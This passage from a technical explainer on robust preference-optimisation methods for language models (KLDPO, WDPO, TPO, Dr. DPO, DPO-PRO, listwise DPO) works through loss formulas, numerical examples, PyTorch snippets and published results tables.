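The loss changes by at most 1 for each unit of margin, so moving v by t raises the loss by at most β‖θ − θ_ref‖t. The average movement is at most ρ, so the right-hand side is an upper bound. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a tiny amount of probability a very long way. With β‖θ − θ_ref‖ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound for the four pairs is 1.1. Taking 0.01 per cent of the total probability from pair 4 and moving it 1,000 units almost reaches this bound.

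In this case, robust training is DPO with an extra penalty that pulls the parameters towards their reference values, and it doesn't give any preference pair more weight. The worst case is also implausible, because it depends on examples unlike any real text. Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that every feature vector has length at most 1, so v can't move that far and the formula is only an upper bound.

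Allowing label flips changes the worst case. Suppose flipping a label counts as a distance of 1. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary then raises the loss most by flipping a tenth of the total probability, all of it from pair 1. Flipping a label raises the loss by the margin, which is 1.51 for pair 1, so the robust loss becomes 1.15. An adversary that flips labels therefore targets the pairs the policy is most confident about, whereas one that reweights pairs targets those the policy gets wrong.

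### The WDPO gradient penalty

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), the companion to KLDPO, uses an order-2 ball and assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the distances allowed. Write gᵢ for the gradient of pair i's loss with respect to its input. A small move δᵢ changes the loss by about gᵢ·δᵢ. If the mean squared length of the moves is at most ρ², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average increase to ρ times the root mean square of the gradient norms. Each training step of WDPO therefore does the following:

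1. Compute the mean DPO loss.
2. Compute the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to its input.
3. Add the penalty ρ √(mean of ‖gᵢ‖²).
4. Take a gradient step on the sum.

By the chain rule, ‖gᵢ‖ is σ(−mᵢ) times the sensitivity of the margin to the input. If that sensitivity is 1, the four norms are 0.18, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.91, and their root mean square is 0.585. At ρ = 0.1, the penalty is therefore 0.058 and the approximate robust loss is 1.058, compared with an exact value of 1.059. At ρ = 1, the approximation gives 1.58, compared with an exact value of 1.65.

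The optimiser can reduce the penalty by raising the margins or by making them less sensitive to the input. If the sensitivities stay fixed, the penalty at ρ = 0.1 strengthens pair 4's pull on the policy by 1.4 per cent and pair 3's by 4.1 per cent. Unlike KL weighting, the method therefore hardly amplifies a wrong label with a high loss. But pair 4 supplies 60 per cent of the pressure to reduce sensitivity, because that pressure grows with the square of σ(−m).

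This limit depends on the logistic loss, whose slope in the margin never exceeds 1. Sahu and Wells also use a gradient penalty for their Wasserstein method, but they fit reward differences by squared error. Its slope grows with the error, so one badly fitted example can dominate the penalty.

### The radius that the theory allows

Xu and colleagues base the penalty on a 2022 theorem by Gao and colleagues, which covers a broad class of losses, including non-convex ones. The theorem bounds the difference between the penalised loss and the order-2 robust loss to order 1/n with high probability, provided the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. A radius of exactly 1/√n would be 0.1 for 100 pairs, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.004 for 60,000.

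A shrinking radius suits sampling error, the difference between a random sample and its population, because that error gets smaller as the dataset grows. More data doesn't reduce the difference between users in two countries, so the theorem doesn't cover the preference shifts that motivate robust DPO.

At a fixed radius, the approximation's accuracy depends on the curvature of the loss. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input is at most H in every direction, the penalised loss is within ½Hρ² of the robust loss. More data does not reduce this error. For the batch, H is ¼, so the error bound is 0.00125 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.125 at ρ = 1. The curvature of a large language model with respect to its embeddings is generally unknown, so the WDPO penalty is a heuristic at a fixed radius.

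The convergence theorem for WDPO applies to log-linear policies that minimise the exact Wasserstein robust loss, so it does not cover the penalised loss. Its rate is n^(−1/4), the same as for KLDPO, but without the exponential factor in the KLDPO bound. Sahu and Wells derive a faster rate for KLDPO that extends to WDPO, also only for the exact loss.

### The squared penalty used in the experiments

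The algorithm that Xu and colleagues trained differs from the one they print. As with the KLDPO weights, computing the penalty separately on each worker made it noisy. They therefore dropped the root and gave each pair its own loss,

ℓᵢ + ρ₀ ‖gᵢ‖²,

where ρ₀ is the robustness setting. They justify this as an upper bound because √x < x when x is greater than 1. For the four pairs, the mean of ‖gᵢ‖² is 0.342, so the squared penalty at ρ₀ = 0.1 is 0.034. That is below the 0.058 it is supposed to bound.

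The mean square often falls below 1 when β is small. At the start of training σ(−m) is ½, so with β = 0.01, as in the Llama runs, the norm ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds 1 only if the input gradient of the log-ratio difference is longer than 200. If its length were 20, the squared penalty at ρ₀ = 0.01 would be 0.0001, compared with a loss of 0.693. Logging the penalty separately shows whether it has any influence.

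The squared penalty corresponds to training with a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ. For a linear loss, the worst-case perturbation is gᵢ/(2λ), and the inner maximum exceeds the loss by ‖gᵢ‖²/(4λ). Training with ρ₀ therefore fixes λ at 1/(4ρ₀), much as KLDPO trains at a fixed temperature. The implied radius is 2ρ₀ times the root mean square gradient, so at ρ₀ = 0.1 the radius for the batch is 0.117. Because this radius changes with the gradients, the published values of ρ₀, 0.005 and 0.01, can't be treated as radii.

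A developer who wants a fixed radius can keep the square root and avoid the noise. To do this, they gather the squared norms from all workers, compute the square root of their mean, R, without tracking gradients, and multiply each worker's squared penalty by ρ/(2R). This gives exactly the gradient of the printed penalty. For the batch, the multiplier at ρ = 0.1 is 0.086.

### Which input the code differentiates

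Tokens are integers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer. Several details of the code determine which Wasserstein ball this represents, and the first to check is the tensor passed to the gradient function.

DPO code usually runs each prompt twice, once with the preferred response and once with the rejected one. Rewording the prompt would change both copies in the same way, so the gradient penalty should add the two copies' gradients before squaring. If the gradients lie along one line with values 3 and −2, this gives 1, whereas squaring them separately and then adding gives 13. Squaring separately lets the adversary change the prompt differently for each response, and it penalises sensitivity that has no effect on the margin.

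The gradient may also include the response embeddings. Each response token is used twice, as an input for predicting later tokens and as a target. Perturbing the embedding changes only the input, so the adversary alters the context in which the model scores the response but not the response itself.

The margin also contains the reference model. If both models receive the altered prompt, the input gradient is zero at the start of training, because the policy equals the reference and the margin is zero for every prompt. The penalty then grows as the policy moves away from the reference, as ρβ‖θ − θ_ref‖ does in the exact case. Most DPO code computes the reference log-probabilities without gradients or stores them in advance, so the penalty covers only the policy's sensitivity, including what it inherited from earlier training, and corresponds to ‖θ‖ instead of ‖θ − θ_ref‖. Xu and colleagues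 do not say which version they used. If the penalty is clearly positive at the first step, the code omits the reference. A version that includes the reference needs a small constant inside the square root, because the root's slope is infinite at zero.

The same radius can also have different effects in different models, because its effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. For example, multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing by ten in the next layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the input gradients ten times smaller.

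### Differentiating twice, or avoiding it

The penalty contains a gradient with respect to the input, so computing its gradient with respect to the parameters requires differentiating through the backward pass. In PyTorch, this means calling `torch.autograd.grad` with `create_graph=True` and then backpropagating through the result. Xu and colleagues list this second gradient computation as a limitation of WDPO, and trained their 8-billion-parameter model only with KLDPO.

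Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, often prevent this second differentiation. To save memory, they combine the steps of attention into one routine with a hand-written backward pass. Automatic differentiation can't continue through that pass unless someone has also written its derivative. The usual fallback is PyTorch's unfused `MATH` backend, which supports double differentiation but stores the full attention matrix. Support changes between versions, so one penalised step on a small model is a useful test before a long job.

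A finite difference avoids the problem. Move each prompt a short distance along its gradient, hold the move constant and measure how much the loss rises:

```python
E = policy.get_input_embeddings()
x = E(prompt_ids).detach().requires_grad_()
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(dpo_losses(x).sum(), x)    # first derivative only
rms = g.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).pow(2).mean().sqrt()   # over the full batch
step = h * g / (rms + 1e-8)
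clean = dpo_losses(E(prompt_ids)).mean()
shifted = dpo_losses(E(prompt_ids) + step).mean()
objective = clean + (rho / h) * (shifted - clean)
```

`dpo_losses` returns one loss per pair and places the same prompt vectors before both responses. The gradient of this objective matches the penalty's gradient when the step h is small. With h = ρ, the objective is the loss at the shifted prompts. For the batch at ρ = 0.1, the shifts are 0.03, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.16, and the objective is 1.059, which agrees with the exact robust loss to three decimal places.

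Rounding can erase very short steps in 16-bit arithmetic. A step of length 0.01 spread evenly over 100,000 coordinates changes each by about 0.00003. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes the change. The code therefore sets h separately from ρ, so that a longer step can be used with a proportionally smaller coefficient.

### Gradient ascent on the embeddings

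For larger moves, an algorithm can carry out the inner search directly. Jian and Yang trace the common recipe to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's 2018 work on adversarial training. It fixes a price γ and, for each example, looks for the δ that maximises

ℓ(z + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖².

The program starts from δ = 0, takes K steps of gradient ascent on δ, and then updates the policy on the perturbed examples with δ held constant. Danskin's theorem justifies treating δ as a constant if the ascent has found the maximum.

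For the four pairs at γ = 1, one ascent step of size 1 moves the pairs by 0.18, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.91, and the penalised expression averages 1.193. Further steps increase these distances to 0.22, 0.52, 0.76 and 0.96, but raise the average only to 1.198. The root mean square distance is then 0.67, so these perturbed pairs are also the worst case for an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.67, with a robust loss of 1.43.

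The ascent reliably finds the maximum when γ is larger than the curvature of the loss, because the quadratic penalty then makes the expression concave. In the batch, any γ above ¼ is enough. With a language model, the developer rarely knows the curvature, and a γ large enough to guarantee concavity might leave almost no perturbation.

When gradient ascent stops short of the maximum, the computed loss is too low. With a fixed penalty weight, an exact search gives an upper bound on the robust loss, but an incomplete search guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. A low training loss under K ascent steps therefore doesn't show that the model is robust to every change within the radius. The method also doesn't test real rewordings, because the perturbed vectors usually match no token in the vocabulary.

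### Sinkhorn sets

A Sinkhorn set replaces the search for a single worst point with an average over many. For each example, the adversary chooses a distribution over altered versions. It pays the transport cost and also ε times the KL divergence of that distribution from a chosen reference distribution ν. By the same argument as for the KL ball, the inner maximum becomes

λε log [ average over z′ drawn from ν of exp( (ℓ(z′) − λc(z′, zᵢ)) / (λε) ) ],

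where c is the ground cost. If c is half the squared distance and ν is uniform over the embedding space, the cost term turns into Gaussian noise of variance ε. The algorithm then draws noisy copies of each example and takes the log-mean-exp of their losses at temperature λε, leaving out a constant that does not affect training.

Suppose we make three copies of pair 3 and noise shifts their margins by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their losses are 1.23, 0.90 and 0.63. The mean loss is 0.92, and the log-mean-exp at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.98. The log-mean-exp gives the copy with the highest loss 55 per cent of the pair's weight, and the pair still counts for a quarter of the batch.

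Perturbing inputs with random noise requires no input gradients, but the noise is a weak adversary in high dimensions. A prompt of 50 tokens with 2,048-dimensional embeddings has 102,400 coordinates, so a random perturbation's component along the loss gradient is typically 1/320 of the perturbation's length. The noise would have to be about 320 times as long as a step along the gradient to have a similar first-order effect on the loss, which might make the prompt unrecognisable.

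A more practical choice for ν is a short list of paraphrases of each prompt. Training computes the DPO loss for every paraphrase and combines them by log-mean-exp, so the adversary works with real text. This method protects only against the kinds of rewording in the list, and each paraphrase adds forward passes. The smoothing also needs careful scaling. Zhu and colleagues list badly scaled entropic regularisation among the choices that can make transport-based methods fail.

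### TPO

TPO, the tri-level method of Jian and Yang, uses separate sets for labels, prompts and groups. Its label set allows the adversary to flip up to a fraction ρ_S of the label probability of each pair. Flipping raises the loss by the margin m, so the adversary does it only when m is positive, and the worst case has a closed form:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ_S max(m, 0).

When ρ_S is below ½, the robust loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ_S)/ρ_S), which is 2.20 for ρ_S = 0.1. Training pushes larger margins back down toward this value, whereas the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

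The prompt set uses half the squared distance between embeddings, and the group set is a total variation ball around the training proportions. Each iteration does the following:

1. Draw a minibatch from every group.
2. For each pair, run K steps of gradient ascent on the prompt embedding at a fixed price γ. After each step, shorten the perturbation if its length exceeds √(2ρ_X), where ρ_X is the prompt radius.
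3. Average the resulting penalised losses within each group and add γρ_X.
4. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its average times a step size, then project the weights back into the group set.
5. Take a policy step on the weighted sum, holding the perturbations and weights constant.

In the batch, pairs 1 and 2 form one group and pairs 3 and 4 the other, with ρ_S = 0.1, ρ_X = 0.005, γ = 1 and a group radius of 0.1. Label robustness raises the average loss from 1.00 to 1.05. Perturbing the prompts by up to 0.1 then raises it to 1.10, and increasing the weight of the harder group from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it to 1.22.

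The term γρ_X in step 3 is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on the policy. It cancels from the group weights if all groups share the same γ and ρ_X, but otherwise a group gains weight simply because the developer gave it a larger γ or ρ_X.

Jian and Yang prove that the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. Like the algorithm, the theorem keeps γ fixed, but it assumes log-linear policies and an exact, unlimited search for each perturbation. The algorithm's search stops after K steps and limits the length of every perturbation. That limit also changes the ball, because a Wasserstein radius restricts only the average movement and would let the adversary move a few prompts much further.

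The main experiment used preferences built from a dataset of emotional texts. Jian and Yang changed the mix of six automatically formed groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, changed the reward that determined the preferences, or did all three. The table shows the percentage of test preferences that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct predicted correctly.

| Method | Synonyms in prompts | Changed preferences | All three shifts | All three, worst group |
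|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| TPO, groups only | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, labels only | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Full TPO | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Prompt perturbation alone accounts for 1.8 of the 2.7 points that full TPO gains under the combined shift, and for nearly all the improvement in the worst group. It also does better than the label component when the preferences change, although it isn't designed for that shift. One explanation is that perturbing embeddings acts as a general regulariser. The results have no standard errors, so the smaller differences between the versions may be noise.

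Jian and Yang also trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on six general benchmarks. The largest gains were on IFEval, which measures whether a response follows explicit instructions. With the best of three label radii for each model, the score rose from 51.3 to 53.1 for the 1B model, from 61.5 to 65.6 for the 3B model and from 75.4 to 79.6 for the 8B model. With no label robustness, it fell by 0.5 points for the 1B model and rose by 2.0 and 2.2 points for the 3B and 8B models. Most other scores changed by less than a point. These benchmarks show that TPO preserved the models' general abilities, but they don't measure a defined shift in prompts or preferences.

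## Training when the preference labels are in doubt

Giving high-loss pairs more weight harms training if many of their labels are wrong. Some methods for unreliable labels therefore give these pairs less weight, while others keep the weights unchanged and treat each label as an uncertain probability.

### Why shift and label noise call for opposite weights

The same 80 to 20 split in the labels, as in the earlier example, can call for opposite changes to the policy. The policy should lean less towards the majority's choice if the 20 per cent come from users who will be more numerous after deployment, but more towards it if those labels are mistakes.

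The table shows the margin that training converges to if the policy can't distinguish the two kinds of rater. Dr. DPO, the method for noisy labels, has its own temperature, β′.

| Method | Final margin | Implied probability of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Plain DPO | 1.39 | 80% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.77 | 94% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

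KLDPO, which Xu and colleagues designed for shifts in users' preferences, moves towards an even split. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 ends up ignoring the minority labels, which is right only if those labels are errors.

A developer can gather evidence on whether high-loss pairs are mislabelled by running plain DPO briefly and having people relabel a sample of the pairs with the highest loss. If the reviewers reverse most of the labels, raising those pairs' weights would amplify labelling errors. If they confirm the labels, or disagree along the lines of region or language, lowering the weights would suppress real users' preferences.

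Working outside preference training, Zhai and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2021 that discards the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and applies robust weights to the rest. If pair 4 is discarded, the exponential weights of the other three pairs in the batch at τ = 1 are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. The developer has to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the method may discard a small minority's pairs.

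### The Dr. DPO loss and its sign

Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced Dr. DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. In terms of the DPO losses ℓᵢ, its objective is

−β′ log[ (1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) ].

This is the log-mean-exp form of KLDPO with τ replaced by −β′. Its derivative with respect to ℓᵢ is the weight

wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) / Σ exp(−ℓⱼ/β′),

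which falls as the loss rises. For the batch of four pairs at β′ = 1, the weights are 0.426, 0.315, 0.211 and 0.047. Pair 4, the hardest, gets about 0.05, whereas KLDPO gives it 0.67. The share of the pull in the next table is the pair's share of the total after multiplying each weight by the DPO factor σ(−m). Plain DPO gives pair 4 a weight of 0.25 and 44 per cent of the pull.

| Temperature | Weight of pair 4, KLDPO | Weight of pair 4, Dr. DPO | Share of pull, KLDPO | Share of pull, Dr. DPO |
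|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.115 | 65% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.047 | 81% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.922 | 0.007 | 96% | 2% |

Since exp(−loss) = σ(m), the Dr. DPO objective at β′ = 1 is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the policy implies for the recorded labels. Plain DPO averages the negative logarithms instead, so a single label with a tiny implied probability can dominate the average. With Dr. DPO at this setting, a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is greatest at a margin of zero and shrinks as the policy agrees or disagrees more strongly with the recorded label.

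The weights come from the policy being trained, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. If the policy learns to rank a correctly labelled pair the wrong way round, that pair's weight becomes too small to correct the policy. The first steps, when the losses are still equal, follow plain DPO and depend on the preferences shared by most of the data.

Wu and colleagues present these as worst-case weights, but they are best-case weights. Their derivation maximises the average of h = log σ(m) over a KL ball around the dataset. A high h means that the policy fits the label well, so the maximisation selects the data most favourable to the policy. In terms of losses, the objective equals

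min over w of [ Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ + β′ KL(w) ].

For the batch at β′ = 1, the weighted loss is 0.547 and the divergence is 0.186, which gives 0.733. Ordinary DPO gives 1.0.

The same sign error affects the paper's theoretical guarantee. Theorem 4.2 states that the Dr. DPO loss, plus a term that vanishes with more data, is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in the ball. But the proof omits the leading minus sign from the Dr. DPO loss, so it bounds the log-likelihood from above and therefore the loss from below. Every ball includes equal weights, which give the batch a loss of 1.0, so the Dr. DPO loss of 0.733 can't be an upper bound. Dr. DPO is better understood as a way to limit the influence of outliers, and it doesn't protect against a shift towards the pairs it down-weights.

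Published comparisons may have confused the two signs. Kim and colleagues describe their Dr. DPO baseline with the formula β′ log[average of exp(ℓ/β′)], which is KLDPO's objective. The formula doesn't show which version their code ran. Passing the four losses through an implementation at temperature 1 shows which objective it uses, since the gradient for pair 4 is 0.047 under Dr. DPO and 0.674 under KLDPO.

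### The claim that DPO is already robust

Wu and colleagues distinguish pairwise noise, where the label is reversed, from pointwise noise, where the responses themselves are poor. They argue that plain DPO already handles pointwise noise. Their argument starts from the problem

max over π of the average reward under π, subject to D(π, π_ref) ≤ η.

With KL as the divergence, the solution is the policy from which DPO is derived, and β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. For a small radius η, β is about √(variance of the reward/(2η)), so quadrupling the radius halves β. If supervised fine-tuning on poor text has produced a bad reference model, a smaller β lets the policy move further from it.

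But this ball surrounds the reference policy rather than the data, and the policy moves within it to raise the reward, so there is no adversary. The result shows that DPO doesn't have to rely completely on its reference model, which is a much weaker property than performing well under the worst distribution in a set.

Two experiments support the advice about β. In both, Wu and colleagues added low-quality text only to the reference model's supervised fine-tuning data. In a film-review task with GPT-2-large, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1 when all the fine-tuning text was poor. In a dialogue task, the best β fell as the share of poor responses rose. Lowering β did not compensate for wrong labels. With 40 per cent of the preference labels reversed, no setting they tried matched training on clean labels.

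### Dr. DPO's results with reversed labels

In the main test, Wu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels. They reversed a share of the training labels at random and compared Dr. DPO with several alternatives, two of which use an assumed error rate ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so its loss is ℓ + εm. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses ℓ − εm/(1 − 2ε). If errors are random and ε is correct, the average rDPO loss equals the loss on clean labels.

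The accuracy columns show how often each policy ordered test pairs correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the policy's answer over the dataset's preferred response. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, no reversals | Accuracy, 20% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, no reversals | Win rate, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
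| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level, 2.6 to 4.1 points above DPO. The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate is 5 points higher with 40 per cent of the labels reversed than with none, although extra errors shouldn't improve a model. The table has no standard errors, so chance may explain much of the reported 12.7-point advantage over DPO.

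Much of the accuracy gain appears before any labels are reversed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method for detecting wrong labels found substantial noise in Anthropic HH, and removing the suspect pairs improved the results of several training methods.

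Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error for Dr. DPO to handle, because the policy learns from the correct labels on similar pairs, which leaves the reversed labels with high losses. If raters consistently favour long answers regardless of quality, the policy learns to do the same, and the wrong labels have low losses. Dr. DPO would then give more weight to those labels and less to the labels from raters who judged well.

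In the other experiments, Dr. DPO won 63.7 per cent of comparisons with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, while DPO won 59.1 per cent. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, the KL divergence from the reference was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so the gains did not come from moving further from the reference. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default and found that the best value falls as noise increases.

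### DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs no judgement about which pairs are wrong. It keeps every pair's weight at 1/n and lets the adversary change only the probability of each label. For a prompt with responses y₁ and y₂, let q be the estimated probability that a rater prefers y₁. The adversary can replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

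The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions. Each pair has its own ball, unlike in the chi-squared method that reweights whole examples.

Write m for the margin of y₁ over y₂. The average loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at an end of the allowed interval:

- if m is positive, p̂ = max(0, q − √(ρq(1 − q)))
- if m is negative, p̂ = min(1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))).

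The adversary always moves the label probability away from the response that the policy favours. If q = 0.8, ρ = 0.1 and the policy favours y₁ by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 when the rater prefers y₁ and 2.127 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.53. The adversary can lower q by √(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.126, to 0.67, which raises the expected loss to 0.78.

Since the two labels' losses differ by m, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on confidence:

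robust loss = average loss under q + c|m|, with c = √(ρq(1 − q)) unless p̂ reaches 0 or 1.

The penalty coefficient is largest for ambiguous labels and zero for certain ones. In the example, the penalty lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.72. If the interval of allowed probabilities includes ½, the best margin is zero, so training encourages the policy to treat both responses as the reference does. At ρ = 0.1, this applies to every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65.

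The whole loss takes a few lines of code:

```python
def dpo_pro_loss(m, q, rho):      # q = probability that y1 is preferred
    shift = (rho * q * (1 - q)).sqrt()
    limit = torch.where(m > 0, q, 1 - q)
    c = torch.minimum(shift, limit)
    return F.softplus(-m) + (1 - q) * m + c * m.abs()
```

Each pair's worst case depends only on that pair, so the average gradient over a random minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the dataset, and there are no weights to normalise across workers. A KL ball around each label would also work, but finding each pair's p̂ would require a short search.

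The worst-case probability isn't unique at a margin of zero, where both labels give the same loss, and every pair has a margin of zero at the first training step. Kim and colleagues claim that the probability is always unique, as Danskin's theorem requires. Their rule breaks the tie in favour of the higher probability, so it replaces 0.8 with 0.93 at the first step. PyTorch sets the derivative of `m.abs()` at zero to 0, so the code above uses q, which is also valid.

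### Hard labels and soft labels

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so q is 1 or 0 and q(1 − q) is zero. The adversary then cannot change q, whatever the radius, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO.

One remedy is to smooth the labels, replacing 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can lower 0.95 to 0.88 when the policy agrees with the label. When it disagrees, the adversary raises 0.95 to 1. The loss for a hard label is therefore

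log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.119 max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang's TPO uses this loss for its label set at a radius of 0.119. The loss rises from 0.2 to 0.38 for pair 1 and from 0.5 to 0.55 for pair 2, but doesn't change for pairs 3 and 4. Pair 4's share of the gradient pull rises slightly, from 44 to 49 per cent, because the penalty reduces the pull of the easy pairs. Smoothed DPO-PRO therefore limits overconfidence in general but does little about a wrong label with a high loss.

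Soft labels let the method treat clear and doubtful pairs differently. Kim and colleagues list several sources:

- the share of votes when several people rate the same pair
- repeated judgements by a language model, averaged
- a numerical preference score that the model gives directly
- the model's probabilities for the tokens that stand for each choice
- the difference between two reward-model scores, converted by the Bradley-Terry formula.

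Each source measures a particular kind of doubt. Querying one judge ten times measures its consistency, so a consistently biased judge still produces labels near 0 or 1. For such a label, with q = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can lower the probability by only 0.03. If only three people rate each pair, a unanimous vote is treated as certain. Smoothing the soft labels slightly prevents this.

### DPO-PRO's experimental results

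Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to supply the true preference probabilities q\*. To add noise, they mixed each probability with its reverse, q = (1 − α)q\* + α(1 − q\*). The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's preferred response, according to a reward model and to GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | Reward model, α = 0.3 | Reward model, α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.6 |
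|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at α = 0.3 both baselines beat all three versions of DPO-PRO on win rate and average reward. For training without noise, the reward model ranks DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.008 first, while GPT-4o-mini ranks it below DPO and Dr. DPO. GPT-4o-mini is a more independent judge, because the reward model's scores partly measure how well each method fitted that model if the same model also produced the labels.

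DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at α = 0.6, an unusual setting in which the labels favour the worse response on average and all the label probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If DPO-PRO trains on these probabilities directly, as the method prescribes, then at ρ = 0.1 the best margin for every pair is zero, and the reference policy minimises the training loss. DPO-PRO may therefore do better because it learns almost nothing from misleading data. This is sensible, but stopping training early might achieve the same result. Including a row for the model before preference training would have tested this explanation.

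The second experiment was based on a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, which had a limited number of live phone calls to allocate. A language model turned an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a one-line reward function for a planning algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. They built 9,500 preference pairs from 190 instructions and queried a language-model judge ten times on each pair to get soft labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these pairs at ρ = 0.1.

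| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, far below DPO's 55.0 per cent. This may be because DPO-PRO discounts preferences that are weak but real. With added noise, DPO-PRO had the highest win rate, at 63.9 per cent. But both robust methods improved considerably when the labels got worse, which suggests that the win rates are noisy or that the added noise had some other effect. At α = 0.3, even a unanimous vote becomes q = 0.7, for which the best margin is 0.22 under DPO-PRO and 0.85 under DPO. DPO-PRO was therefore again training the policy to stay close to its reference.

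In examples from the noisy runs, the DPO-PRO model was more cautious than the DPO model. When asked to favour midday calls, the DPO model rewarded two time slots, from 10:30 to 12:30 and from 12:30 to 3:00, while the DPO-PRO model rewarded only the second. When asked to favour young and elderly mothers, the DPO model also rewarded low education and low income, neither of which the instruction mentioned. The DPO-PRO model added only low education.

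### Ranked lists

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* extends label robustness to rankings of K responses. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a rater picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice has probability exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the remaining responses, where a response's score is β log(π/π_ref). For two responses, this is the preference model DPO uses.

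The adversary can move up to ρ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking, so the ball is one of total variation and works with hard labels. The robust loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss of the recorded ranking + ρ × highest loss of any ranking.

Sorting the responses by score finds the worst of the K! possible rankings. The loss is highest when the highest-scoring responses are chosen last, so the worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. If three responses have scores 1, 0 and −1 and the recorded ranking agrees with the policy, its loss is 0.72. The reversed ranking has a loss of 3.72, so the robust loss at ρ = 0.1 is 1.02. Computing it takes one additional sort and a second loss calculation, both using existing scores. For two responses, the robust loss is again log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ max(m, 0).

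For fixed lists and log-linear policies, the objective is convex, and stochastic subgradient steps need on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best robust loss. The paper compares this with the 1/ε⁴ that Mandal and colleagues state for total variation DPO, but that method solves a harder problem because it reweights whole pairs across a dataset. In the experiments, the robust loss largely preserved performance on clean rankings and helped most when noise affected the top ranks. It also made longer lists more useful when a reward model ranked the policy's own responses.

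### Labels requested during training

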